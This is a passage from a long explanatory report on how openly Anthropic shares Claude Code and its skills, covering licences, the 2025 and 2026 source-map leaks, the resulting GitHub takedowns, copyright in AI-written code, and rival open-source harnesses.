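The restriction does less to keep the know-how from spreading. Anyone can read in the Word skill that a .docx file is a ZIP archive of XML files, and that the recommended library can create new documents but not open existing ones, so the agent should unzip an existing file and edit the XML. US copyright law protects Anthropic's wording and scripts but not facts or methods like these, so a competitor can read the skill and write its own version. OpenAI has its own document skills, so the licence probably creates little more than some rewriting work for a large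 rival.

Anthropic has opened the entire format and most of its published skills, but it has kept the rights to four skills that its own products depend on. Those four are probably among the most valuable in the collection.

### Sharing know-how

An MCP server's code usually stays with whoever runs it, and if they shut the server down, agents lose the ability it gave them. Anyone who copies a skill's folder has all its instructions and code, and nobody can withdraw the copy by switching off a server. But a skill cannot grant access to Slack or any other outside system.

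The know-how can be quite specific. A skill in the library of Kassis and colleagues includes a warning that measuring 100 cells in each of three mice gives a sample of three, not 300. A model that misses this can write code that runs perfectly but gives a worthless result. Anthropic's example, a PDF skill, is more mechanical. Claude could already understand PDFs but had limited ability to work with them, for example to fill in forms. The skill supplies instructions for filling in forms and a script that extracts the form fields.

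Some companies now use skills for work that would otherwise need an MCP server. According to *@skills* (2026), Cloudflare, Expo, Stripe and Sentry each offer a command-line program together with a skill containing instructions that any agent can follow to use it. Agents get access through the program, so the company doesn't have to maintain a server for them.

There is some direct evidence that skills make agents more capable. Zhang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that agents attempt with and without skills, carefully chosen skills raised the completion rate by 16.2 percentage points. Skills that the models wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. Copying a good skill can therefore give a rival's agent an ability it could not have written down for itself, which is a fairly pure case of capability spillover.

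The gains are less reliable outside such tests. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites another benchmark, on software projects, that found limited gains overall and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which the benefit became fragile once agents had to find the right skill among 34,000. Kassis and colleagues write that a skill can't help with a task the model already does well, so the value of a given skill should fall as models improve.

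A skill also depends on the agent that loads it. In Kassis and colleagues' library, 105 of the 163 skills include scripts, which a model cannot run without a harness.

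## Claude Code: a public program under a proprietary licence

Anyone can download Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and until April 2026 anyone could open the download in a text editor and work out most of what it did. But Anthropic has kept all rights in the code and, as of early December 2026, has not released the source.

### What a user downloads

For the program's first fourteen months, many users got Claude Code from npm, a public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. In 2025 the registry's page for the package, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, showed 947,455 downloads a week. The package contained the program as a single JavaScript file, cli.js, which Anthropic had minified. Minifying strips out everything a computer doesn't need, such as comments, spacing and descriptive names. An invented function shows the effect:

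```javascript
// Ask first unless the user has allowed this command.
function askFirst(command, allowed) {
  if (!allowed.includes(command)) {
    return "Allow Claude to run this command?";
  }
}
```

After minifying, it might look like this:

```javascript
function a(b,c){if(!c.includes(b))return"Allow Claude to run this command?"}
```

A computer runs both versions the same way. The short version lacks the comment and the helpful names, but a reader can still see the logic and the exact wording of the message.

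In *Claude Code Open Source?*, a March 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, ryanthedev reported finding the whole Claude Code program inside the Claude Agent SDK and wondered whether Anthropic had included it by mistake. According to the post, the file's copyright notice included the line "Want to see the unminified source? We're hiring!", so Anthropic evidently expected people to look at the code.

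Claude Code also has a public GitHub repository, but it doesn't contain the core program's source. Its README, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, covers installation, bug reports and a set of plugins that add commands and agents. CodeNote's comparison of coding agents' licences incorrectly states that Claude Code's source is on GitHub.

The repository also has a changelog, so users can read about fixes, but they have no source code in which to check them. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 reported a fix to the tools that read and write files. Before the fix, the tools could reach files outside the folder the user had approved if someone swapped a symlink (a file that points to another location) after the permission check.

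In mid-April 2026, about two weeks after the second source leak, Anthropic began distributing Claude Code through npm as a native binary, which the operating system runs directly, instead of a JavaScript bundle. The standalone installer already used this binary. The change came in version 2.1.113, and the release notes (Anthropic, 2026) do not give secrecy as a reason. By August, the main npm package contained little more than an installer, a wrapper and the licence, according to a file list from Tech Dev Notes. The installer fetches the binary from a separate package for each operating system.

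The change makes the program harder to read, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic compiles Claude Code with Bun, a toolkit that packs a program's JavaScript into one file with the engine that runs it. The minified text is therefore probably still inside the binary, and someone with the right tool could extract it.

### What the terms forbid

*Is Claude Code Open Source?* quotes the licence file in the GitHub repository, a single line that reserves all rights to Anthropic and makes use subject to the company's Commercial Terms of Service. However, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's legal page, *法律和合规*, applies the commercial terms to Team, Enterprise and API customers and the consumer terms to Free, Pro and Max users.

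In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* recorded a sentence of restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms. Without Anthropic's express approval, a customer may not resell the services or access them to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. A customer also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the services, or help anyone else do any of this. Nearly the same sentence, without the ban on resale, appears in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect nine months before Claude Code came out. Anthropic therefore didn't write the restrictions for its harness, and they cover Claude Code because its licence refers to the commercial terms.

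Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are more specific. They prohibit developing anything that competes with Anthropic's services, and they prohibit decompiling the software or otherwise turning it into human-readable form, except where the law doesn't allow such a ban. The exception matters in the European Union, where a lawful user may decompile a program in some circumstances to make other software work with it. The terms also leave open-source components under their own licences. In Claude Code, these include Ink, a library for drawing text interfaces in a terminal.

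ConductAtlas notes that the commercial terms don't define "competing". Read literally, the sentence could cover a company that uses Claude Code to write its own coding agent, or one that runs a rival agent on Claude. Anthropic doesn't seem to apply it that broadly. OpenCode competes directly with Claude Code, yet the January 2026 block stopped only its use of Claude subscriptions, and developers can still connect it to Claude with an API key. The wording still lets Anthropic decide later that a particular rival has gone too far. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks, but that count is weak evidence of how common Anthropic's version is, because the examples include a Stripe clause about government and utility businesses.

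By November 2026 Anthropic had added rules for companies that want to offer Claude Code inside their own products, such as a website that gives each customer a ready-made programming environment:

- The company must install the binary exactly as Anthropic publishes it, and may not remove or restrict any of its sign-in methods.
- Each end user must sign in with their own account or key and pay for their own usage. The company may not buy Claude usage and resell it.
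- The company may state in plain text that its product runs Claude Code, but may not use the name or logo as part of its own branding.

These rules allow fairly broad use of the program. A hosting company can give Claude Code to thousands of customers, but it can't fix a bug, replace the part that decides when to summarise a conversation, or remove a feature its customers dislike. Developers who want to put their own interface on the harness can use the Claude Agent SDK, which has its own conditions.

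### Legible, secret and permitted

After the second leak, Nikita Savchenko argued in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years* that the leak had revealed much less than the headlines suggested. Savchenko has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells AfterPack, a tool for making JavaScript hard to read, but his measurements are specific. The cli.js file was 13 MB and 16,824 lines long. Anthropic had shortened its variable names but used none of the usual techniques for hiding how code works, such as encrypting the text inside it or scrambling the order of operations.

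A script extracted 147,992 pieces of text from the file in 1.47 seconds, including the system prompts (the standing instructions the harness sends to the model) and the tool descriptions. Savchenko then gave the file to Claude, which explained what the code did. Months earlier, another developer, Geoffrey Huntley, had used language models to turn the bundle back into readable TypeScript, the language it was written in. Savchenko concludes that minifying was never a form of security, and that language models have removed what little protection it gave.

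Much of this is right. Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, had made the same point a year earlier in *Claude Code*, a spring 2025 Latent Space interview, where he said that "there's nothing that secret in the source" and that anyone could decompile it. The title exaggerates a little, since Claude Code had been out for thirteen months when the leak happened. The bigger problem is that "public" can mean three things, and the argument establishes only some of them.

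It was fairly easy to work out what the bundled code did, and easier with a good language model. But a model translating minified code has to guess the original names, and it can't recover comments explaining why a programmer chose one method over another. Those comments are often what another engineer would most want.

Secrecy depends on whether outsiders can find something out. The system prompts weren't secret, because they were plain text in a file that anyone could download. Other details were secret until the leak, which Savchenko concedes exposed internal comments, the original layout of 1,884 files and an unreleased mode called KAIROS that would let Claude Code run on its own in the background. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the program's logic was already in cli.js. Either the bundle left out the code for KAIROS, or the code was there and readers had missed it. In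 both cases, they learned something new from the leak.

Permission to copy code is a legal matter, separate from whether the code is readable or secret. Anyone can read a novel sold in a bookshop, but only the publisher may print copies. Similarly, by putting cli.js on npm, Anthropic let people download and run it under its terms, but gave nobody the right to publish a modified version. Copyright still applied, so Anthropic could object to copies of code it had already made public.

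Secrecy does matter for some legal claims. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, so Anthropic would have a hard time claiming the system prompts as trade secrets. Its 2024 commercial terms likewise exempt publicly available information from a customer's duty of confidentiality. The ban on reverse engineering has no such exemption, but as a contract term it binds only people who have agreed to it. Someone who read cli.js on a website that displays npm packages, without opening a Claude account, may not have agreed to anything. Copyright would still stop that person from republishing the file but, as with Anthropic's document skills, not from writing their own version.

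So Savchenko is right that anyone determined could already have learned most of Claude Code's methods, which matters a lot for capability spillover. But the licence still served a purpose. It kept other developers from building directly on Anthropic's code, which would have been much quicker than reading it, understanding it and writing their own.

### Why Anthropic says it is closed

The clearest explanation on record is in the Latent Space interview, where the hosts asked Cherny and Cat Wu, the product manager, why Claude Code wasn't open source. The first answer was that they were looking into it. Cherny then said that the team was small and that managing outside contributions is a full-time job, as several members knew from maintaining their own open-source projects.

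One of the hosts, Swyx, replied that Anthropic could make the code source-available, which avoids much of that trouble. Cherny agreed, then gave what sounds more like a reason not to worry about the question. He said the "secret sauce" was all in the model and Claude Code was "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model", so there wasn't much in the source to see. Wu said the team mostly changed the program to make it simpler.

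Neither answer really explains the licence. Maintenance is a good reason to turn down contributions, but a company can publish code and ignore every change it is sent. If the source contains nothing valuable, Anthropic would lose little by publishing it, which is an argument for opening it. Cherny also said the team rewrote the program from scratch every three or four weeks. That would have made outside contributions harder to use, but it is also only a reason to turn them down. Neither of them mentioned competitors, safety or the spread of agent capability. The interview is therefore no evidence that any of these motivated the decision, and weak evidence that they didn't, since people promoting a product on a podcast would probably not volunteer that they wanted to hold back rivals.

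The explanation is also less convincing now. By March 2026 the source had grown to around 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). That is hard to call a thin wrapper, although much of the code could be menus, settings and the terminal display, which Cherny said had taken a lot of effort, rather than code that makes the agent better at its work. Anthropic is also far larger than it was when it couldn't spare people to review contributions.

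### The open harnesses of Anthropic's rivals

OpenAI took the other course almost immediately. It released Codex CLI in April 2025, two months after Claude Code, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

OpenAI's Codex harness was open source months before August 20, 2026, the date Open Source For You's *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Harness Framework* (2026) gives for its opening. Willison noted in February that it was open source and in OpenAI's public repository, and in July OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex* contrasted it with Claude Code's closed harness. OpenAI's own post, *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026), is dated August 14 and doesn't announce a change of licence. It describes the harness as already open and invites other companies to build on it.

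The post mainly adds a guide to three ways of doing that. A script can call `codex exec` to run one job and get a structured answer back. A program can use the Codex SDK to start and resume tasks. A product with a built-in agent can connect to the Codex app-server, which keeps conversations open, reports each step as it happens and passes on requests for approval. As a demonstration, OpenAI built Relay, a dashboard for a fictional shipping business. A user picks a delayed shipment and clicks a button, Codex looks up the options through the application's own MCP tools, and a person has to approve before the agent rebooks anything.

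The post lists companies already using Codex like this, including GitHub, JetBrains and Cisco. In a pilot by Thrive Holdings and Crete, a tax-preparation workflow built on Codex handled 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by about a third. These examples come closer to evidence of spillover than a download count would, but OpenAI chose them and doesn't report how the companies would have done with another harness.

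OpenAI keeps model access and its managed services separate from the open code, so it can give the harness away and charge for the model. One would expect this from a company that believed what Cherny said about Claude Code, that the value is in the model. Anthropic could apparently have done the same, so this belief doesn't explain why OpenAI opened its harness and Anthropic didn't.

By November 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had published dsh-superagent under the MIT licence. Inc. Russia reports that journalists called it a direct answer to Claude Code and Codex. The agent watches a GitHub repository for events. A permanent router receives each event and assigns the work to separate models, which can run in parallel. The agent acts only after the development team explicitly permits it. DeepSeek presents it as a research project and admits that some features in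 its description don't exist yet. The company has published no test results and no speed or cost figures. The project has about 4,600 stars on GitHub.

| Agent | Licence | Core source published by its owner | May a rival change and sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Proprietary | No | No |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
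| dsh-superagent (DeepSeek) | MIT | Yes, as a prototype | Yes |

CodeNote gives the licences for the first three agents, and Inc. Russia gives DeepSeek's. A fifth company, SpaceX's AI business, also publishes the source of its agent, Grok Build, according to the newsletter writer rickhigh. Anthropic is therefore the exception among the large developers. Its licence withholds less than it would if Claude Code were the only good harness, because a startup that needs an agent can begin with Codex's code, change whatever it likes, and miss only the things that Claude Code does better.

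An open harness has limits too. Willison also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness in place, so the models learn to use its tools and recover from its errors. Even with all of the harness's code, a developer who connects another company's model to it probably won't get its full performance.

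## The source-map leaks and the takedown notices

Anthropic has accidentally published the readable source of Claude Code at least twice, each time in a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code back to the original source. An error report from compressed code is nearly useless on its own. It might place a failure at character 48,211 of line 7, in a function called `a`. A debugging tool can use the source map to turn that into a file, a line and a name that the programmer recognises.

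### How a source map gives back the original

A map for the small permission function in the previous section would look like this, with the long strings cut short:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "cli.js",
  "sources": ["src/askFirst.js"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Ask first unless the user has allowed this command.\nfunction askFirst(command, allowed) {..."],
  "names": ["askFirst", "command", "allowed"],
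  "mappings": "AACA,SAASA,EAASC,EAASC,..."
}
```

The `mappings` string is a chain of short codes that tie positions in the compressed file to positions in the original. The first `EAASC` decodes to 2, 0, 0, 9 and 1, each relative to the previous code. In order, they mean two characters further along the compressed line, the same source file, the same line in that file, nine characters further along that line, and the next name on the list. That name is `command`, so the `b` in the compressed function stands for `command`.

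Recovering the source doesn't require that decoding. The `sources` field lists the path of every original file, and `sourcesContent` holds the full text of each one, comments included. A short script can pair the two lists and write each text to a file at the matching path. SourcePulse's *claude-code-sourcemap* describes a project that did this with the 2026 map and recovered about 4,756 files. Of these, 1,884 were TypeScript, and most of the rest were probably from outside libraries.

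The `sourcesContent` field is optional, but build tools often fill it in, so developers usually keep source maps out of the software they ship. Next.js, a popular website toolkit, turns source maps off in production builds "to prevent you leaking your source", according to its documentation page *productionBrowserSourceMaps*.

### The 2025 leak and the notices of March 10

Some of the first Claude Code packages on npm included full source maps. Noqta (2026) names versions 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, while InfoQ (2026) reports more than one such release in 2025 without giving version numbers. Anthropic pulled the packages, and *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) reports that the company also had npm's cache purged. By then other people had the files. One developer recovered the source from the undo history of the text editor Sublime Text, and hundreds of people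 copied the source from a GitHub repository posted under the username dnakov.

The wider press picked up the episode in April but misdescribed it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a dev trying to reverse-engineer its coding tool* (2025) described a developer who got a copyright notice for trying to work out the program's code, and Axios repeated that version a year later. If that version were right, Anthropic would have used copyright against somebody's own reconstruction of a program that anyone could download. That would be much more aggressive than removing copies of files that Anthropic wrote and released by mistake.

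GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, including two from Anthropic dated March 10, 2025. In one, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove dnakov's repository. In the other, Anthropic (2025) asked it to remove OpenAGI, a coding assistant by the user mandeep511.

Both repositories contained leaked source. A post on Hacker News said that Anthropic had published Claude Code with full source maps and later removed them, and that the poster had extracted the code to learn from it. Commenters linked to the system prompt at a path beginning `src/constant` in dnakov's repository. That folder layout comes from the original project and can't be recovered from a single minified file. Minified JavaScript also contains no TypeScript, but OpenAGI's readme, which Anthropic quoted in its notice, described the program as built from TypeScript code "extracted from the official Claude Code package".

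Anthropic's answers on GitHub's form fit this too. Both times, it answered no when asked whether it claimed any technological measures that controlled access to the work. Bypassing such measures is a separate violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), so a company complaining about decompiling would have had some reason to answer yes.

One fork of dnakov's repository had "reversed" in its name, but a stranger chose that name. It is a little less certain that TechCrunch meant one of these two notices. It probably meant the one against dnakov, whose repository was copied far more, and if so, "reverse-engineer" was the wrong word.

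In its takedown notices, Anthropic gave its own public GitHub repository as the location of the original work, although that repository doesn't contain the core program. In the OpenAGI notice, it added that the repository had contained additional files when first created. Either some source was briefly public there as well as on npm, or whoever filled in the form simplified, but the files were Anthropic's in both cases.

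### Why one notice can remove hundreds of repositories

A fork is a user's copy of a repository, which GitHub keeps linked to the one it came from. A repository and all its forks make up a network. GitHub used to disable the whole network whenever it disabled the parent repository. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) ended that practice because forks can differ a lot from their parent, and required copyright owners to investigate and name each fork.

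The readme of GitHub's public archive of notices describes two exceptions. If the sender names every existing fork and people are still forking the repository when the notice arrives, GitHub disables the new forks too. GitHub also disables the whole network if it has more than 100 repositories and the sender states, after reviewing a representative number, that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the parent.

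Anthropic's two notices of March 10 used one exception each. In one, Anthropic named 11 forks of OpenAGI, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories, including the parent. In the other, it named fewer than 200 forks of dnakov's repository and added the sentence about a representative number, and GitHub disabled 438 repositories. Both notices were revisions that GitHub's staff had requested. Anthropic had therefore used the rule for large networks a year before that rule caused it trouble.

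### Two leaks or three

Noqta counts two leaks. CodePawl counts three, in February 2025, around September 2025, and in March 2026, but gives no version number, link or recovered copy for the September leak.

The two 2025 versions that Noqta names, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, both date from Claude Code's first weeks. Version 0.2.28 cannot be the September 2025 release, because Claude Code had passed version 1.0 well before then, so assigning one leak to each version doesn't reconcile the counts. Most likely there were two leaks, the first of which spanned more than one release, and someone counting releases could arrive at three.

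### The leak of March 31, 2026

The second leak was larger because the program had grown. Version 2.1.88 of the npm package included a source map, cli.js.map. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* gives its size as 59.8 MB, and CodePawl gives the same size in binary megabytes, 57 MB. The map was more than four times the size of the 13 MB program.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, noticed the file, decoded it and posted the result on X, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The decoded code ran to about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, including features Anthropic had not yet released. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*, citing The Register, adds that the map pointed to a ZIP archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, which would have been a second route to the same material. *Inside Claude Code*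 dates the release to March 30, while most other accounts date it to March 31, perhaps because of time zones.

Anthropic withdrew the version, and the public sequence now jumps from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. The company described the incident to Axios as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach," and said that no customer data had leaked. In remarks quoted by PiunikaWeb (2026), Boris Cherny said that the release process had a few manual steps and that the team had done one of them incorrectly. He promised more automatic checks and said that mistakes like this come from the process, not from one person.

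### Was it a bug in Bun?

NodeSource, a company that sells tools for running JavaScript, blamed the leak on Anthropic's release process, though it said a bug in Bun, the toolkit Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, had produced the source map. According to NodeSource, a missing line in a settings file called `.npmignore` then let the map into the package. npm publishes everything in a project folder unless that file, or a list in the project's main settings, excludes it. A bug report filed with the Bun project in early 2026, number 28001, described source maps that appeared even when a developer had turned development mode off.

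Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, rejected this. He replied that the bug was in Bun's development server for web pages, which Claude Code, a terminal program, doesn't use (quoted in AkitaOnRails, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*, 2026). Sumner is not a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs its team, as he disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). But clearing Bun left the blame with his own employer. NodeSource and AkitaOnRails both date the purchase a year too early.

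The code is better evidence than the denial. On March 11, robobun (2026), a bot account on the Bun project, proposed a repair titled *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles*. It changes the part of Bun that serves web pages. Because of a bug, that server attached maps to the JavaScript it sent to browsers and made the map files reachable at a web address. The server does not write files into a folder for upload to npm. Robobun proposed the repair 20 days before the leak, so it was not written to protect Anthropic.

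The other half of NodeSource's theory, that somebody forgot to exclude map files from the package, is more plausible, and AkitaOnRails and Noqta also suggest it. But if the exclusion had always been missing and nothing else had kept the map out, every release would have contained it, and the reports concern only 2.1.88. Something must normally have removed the map, or prevented the build from making one, and failed that day. That fits Cherny's account of a skipped or botched manual step better than it fits a permanent gap in the settings. Cherny didn't say which step it was. An automatic check that stops any release containing a .map file would have caught the mistake whatever its cause, and Anthropic had good reason to have one after the 2025 leak.

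### The takedown of 8,100 repositories

Anthropic's notice reached GitHub late on the day of the leak. It named the repository nirholas/claude-code, which contained the leaked source, and 96 of its forks. Anthropic's lawyer also alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent. The network had more than 100 repositories, so GitHub applied the same rule as in 2025 and disabled the whole network, about 8,100 repositories.

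This time the allegation was wrong. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that many of the disabled repositories were forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, made to suggest fixes or write plugins. GitHub's action could reach them only because nirholas/claude-code was in the same fork network as Anthropic's repository. In 2025, dnakov's repository had apparently started its own network, so nearly every fork in it would have been a copy of the leak.

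| Date of notice | Repository named | Forks named | Repositories GitHub disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | dnakov/claude-code | Fewer than 200 | 438 |
| March 10, 2025 | mandeep511/OpenAGI | 11 | 15 |
| March 31, 2026 | nirholas/claude-code | 96 | About 8,100 |

PiunikaWeb collected complaints from fork owners. Danila Poyarkov had only forked the public repository. Daniel San's fork contained skills, examples and documentation. The developer Theo, of t3.gg, had only edited a skill in his fork. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the episode DMCA abuse and said it is illegal to send a notice against something that doesn't infringe copyright.

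The DMCA makes a sender liable for damages only if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes. Cherny said that the extra takedowns were "not intentional". Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Ars Technica. If they are right, Anthropic probably has no liability. But GitHub's rule for large networks relies on the sender having checked a representative number of forks, and a fair sample of this network would very likely have included some without any leaked code. Somebody probably looked only at the 96 on the list, or used the standard sentence without considering what else was in the network. GitHub could also have noticed the problem, since it knew which repository the network started from.

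The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except nirholas/claude-code and the 96 named forks. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lets a copyright owner revise or retract a notice. The request left 97 repositories disabled, about 1.2% of the original number. Some of the unnamed forks could also have contained the leak, but Anthropic chose not to pursue them.

The retraction saved the affected developers some time. Without it, each could have sent a counter notice, and GitHub would have restored the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner went to court. GitHub does not decide who is right in this process, and its archive has a disclaimer that posting a notice implies no judgment about its merits.

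GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories because of one notice, and many contained no leaked code. Press accounts misreported this. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) treated every repository as a copy of the source. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* counted more than 8,100 takedown requests, following *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) on the blog IPKat. That count can't be right, because the IPKat article also reports that GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

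The notice did little to limit the code's spread. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that people had uploaded it to decentralised servers, where no single host can act on a takedown notice. The reconstruction that SourcePulse describes had 7,682 stars on GitHub four days after it was created.

### Copyright in code that Claude wrote

A takedown notice relies on the sender's claim to own a copyright. Some critics think Anthropic may not own one in Claude Code, because Claude wrote most of it. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. It also cites repeated public statements by Anthropic's staff that Claude writes their code.

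The second step has good support. In an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, transcribed by Versolexis, Cherny said that Claude Code wrote "100% of my code" and that he had not edited a line by hand since November. Jenkins cites a figure of around 90% for Claude Code as a whole. Review may not fully restore human judgment, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave part of that work to a team of Claude instances when it became the new bottleneck. In the Bun repair discussed above, Claude is credited as a co-author of the change and its test, and it also posted the reviews that approved them.

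The first step is weaker than it sounds, because the court ruled against Stephen Thaler after he tried to register an image with a machine as its only author. Anthropic would name its engineers as the authors and argue that they used Claude as a tool. The US Copyright Office decides such cases by how much the person contributed. It refuses protection when the system rather than the person determines what the Office calls the traditional elements of authorship. It also says that prompts alone usually don't give a person enough control. But it protects what people add, including how they select and arrange the material. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual AI-made images.

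By that standard, Claude Code would probably be a mix of protected and unprotected parts. Code that people wrote in the program's early months would qualify, as would prompts they wrote themselves and probably some of the overall structure. Functions that Claude wrote from a one-line request might not. That would be enough to support the notices against literal copies, since anyone who republishes all 1,900 files republishes the protected parts too. The 2025 notices have an even stronger basis, because they concerned an earlier version of the program, which presumably had more human writing in it.

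Anthropic can also send takedown notices without a court deciding the question. A US company generally has to register a work with the Copyright Office before it can sue over it, and the Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from the claim. A takedown notice requires neither registration nor disclosure. The question would probably reach a court only if someone whose copy Anthropic had removed sent a counter notice and Anthropic then sued. That person would be in the unattractive position of defending the publication of a company's leaked source code.

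### claw-code and the law on rewrites

Sigrid Jin's overnight rewrite became the best-known result of the leak. Jenkins reports that Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core agent architecture in Python and published it as claw-code, which soon passed 100,000 stars. A version in Rust, another programming language, followed. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave Jin credits for its models, which Jin said had greatly helped. So two of Anthropic's competitors supplied the AI for the work, though only one of them apparently meant to. (PiunikaWeb also lists OpenCode among the rewrites, but OpenCode is older than the leak, and Anthropic had blocked its subscription logins in January.)

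wshoffner.dev describes the rewrites as "clean-room reimplementations" that Anthropic can't legally stop. In a clean room, one group studies the original program and writes a description of what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original code, builds a new program from the description. The best-known example is *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Altai discovered that one of its programmers had copied about 30% of a product from a competitor's code. It locked that code away and had other programmers rewrite the copied parts. The court held that the rewritten version didn't infringe.

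claw-code did not come about that way. AkitaOnRails points out that its readme admits direct study of the exposed code and mentions a "parity audit", a check of the rewrite against a local archive. Jenkins quotes a remark that in AI rewrites "the separation is architectural, not cognitive". Altai could show that its second team had never seen the code. With a language model it is hard to show even what was in the context window when it wrote a given function.

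A rewrite can be lawful without a clean room, which is mainly a way to prove that nobody copied. Reading code doesn't infringe copyright, so NodeSource's warning that any competitor who read the leak is "contaminated" is fair only as a point about evidence. Infringement depends on how much protected expression ended up in the new program. Under the test set out in *Altai*, a court first breaks the original program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines. At each level it removes what copyright doesn't cover, such as ideas, methods, and anything required by efficiency or outside standards. Then it compares what is left with the new program.

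In the earlier example of the permission function, a Python program that asks the user before running any unlisted command shares only an idea with Claude Code. If it has the same 30 functions in the same order, with the same names and the same wording in every prompt, it is closer to a translation, which needs the owner's permission even though every line is in a different language. Codex could have produced either from the leaked files, depending on what Jin asked for. The project says independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it, but an audit that looks for copied lines would miss a translation.

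Jenkins thinks claw-code is probably a derivative work, partly because an AI-written program likely lacks originality. This seems to confuse ownership with copying. If claw-code has no human author, Jin may own no copyright in it, but that doesn't show that claw-code took anything from Claude Code. Jenkins is more convincing on the possible defences. In cases involving Sega and Sony, courts allowed companies to copy code temporarily while working out how to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse part of a programming interface so that developers could apply their existing skills. These cases help claw-code less, because it doesn't need to work with Claude Code and does the same job for the same users. Anthropic might also lose subscriptions to it, which would count against fair use.

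The doubt about AI authorship matters much more in this dispute than in the one over literal copies. The test removes unprotected material before comparing the programs, so every function that Claude wrote without enough human direction would be excluded from the comparison. What remained might be small, and a rewrite in another language might share little of it. Anthropic could therefore be right to take down every copy of its source and still lose a case against claw-code. The notices described here named only repositories that held copies of the source, and forks of those repositories. At the end of April 2026, Jenkins wrote that claw-code was still online.

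## The Claude Agent SDK: using the harness under Anthropic's terms

Developers can't get Claude Code's source from Anthropic, but they can use the finished program in their own software through the Claude Agent SDK, a library for Python and TypeScript. The SDK starts Claude Code in the background, gives it a task and returns the results.

Anthropic first released the library as the Claude Code SDK, a name that suggested a tool for writing code, and renamed it the Claude Agent SDK on September 29, 2025. In Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company's staff had been using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking, and that it had begun to power almost all of Anthropic's major agent loops.

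Version 0.1.0 also stopped loading Claude Code's system prompt and the machine's settings files by default, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The old defaults suited a programmer at a terminal, but a customer-support agent has no use for instructions about a command-line tool, and one developer's private settings could affect a live service. Anthropic later seems to have reversed part of this change. According to its *Agent SDK overview*, skills, commands and memory files now load automatically, as they do in Claude Code.

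### Running Claude Code as a subprocess

A subprocess is a program that another program starts and controls. This script, adapted from the examples in Anthropic's *Claude Agent SDK for Python* (2026), hands over the earlier job of repairing auth.ts:

```python
import anyio
from claude_agent_sdk import query, ClaudeAgentOptions

async def main():
    options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
        cwd="/srv/shop",
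        allowed_tools=["Read", "Edit", "Bash"],
        max_turns=10,
    )
    job = "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts"
    async for message in query(prompt=job, options=options):
        print(message)

anyio.run(main)
```

`query` starts the copy of Claude Code that comes with the library and passes it the prompt and options. Claude Code then does the job as it would in a terminal, so the script contains no loop or tools of its own. As it works, Claude Code sends back JSON messages, which the library turns into Python objects for the script to print. The library has separate error types for when the Claude Code program is missing, when it fails, and when the library can't parse its reply.

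Anthropic therefore includes the whole program in the library on purpose, which answers the question ryanthedev raised on Hacker News in March 2026.

Claude Code runs the tools listed in `allowed_tools` without asking, but the model can still request others, and the permission settings determine whether those run. If a developer lists only `Read` to get a read-only agent but sets the permission mode to `acceptEdits`, the agent can still edit files. To block a tool, the developer has to name it in `disallowed_tools`.

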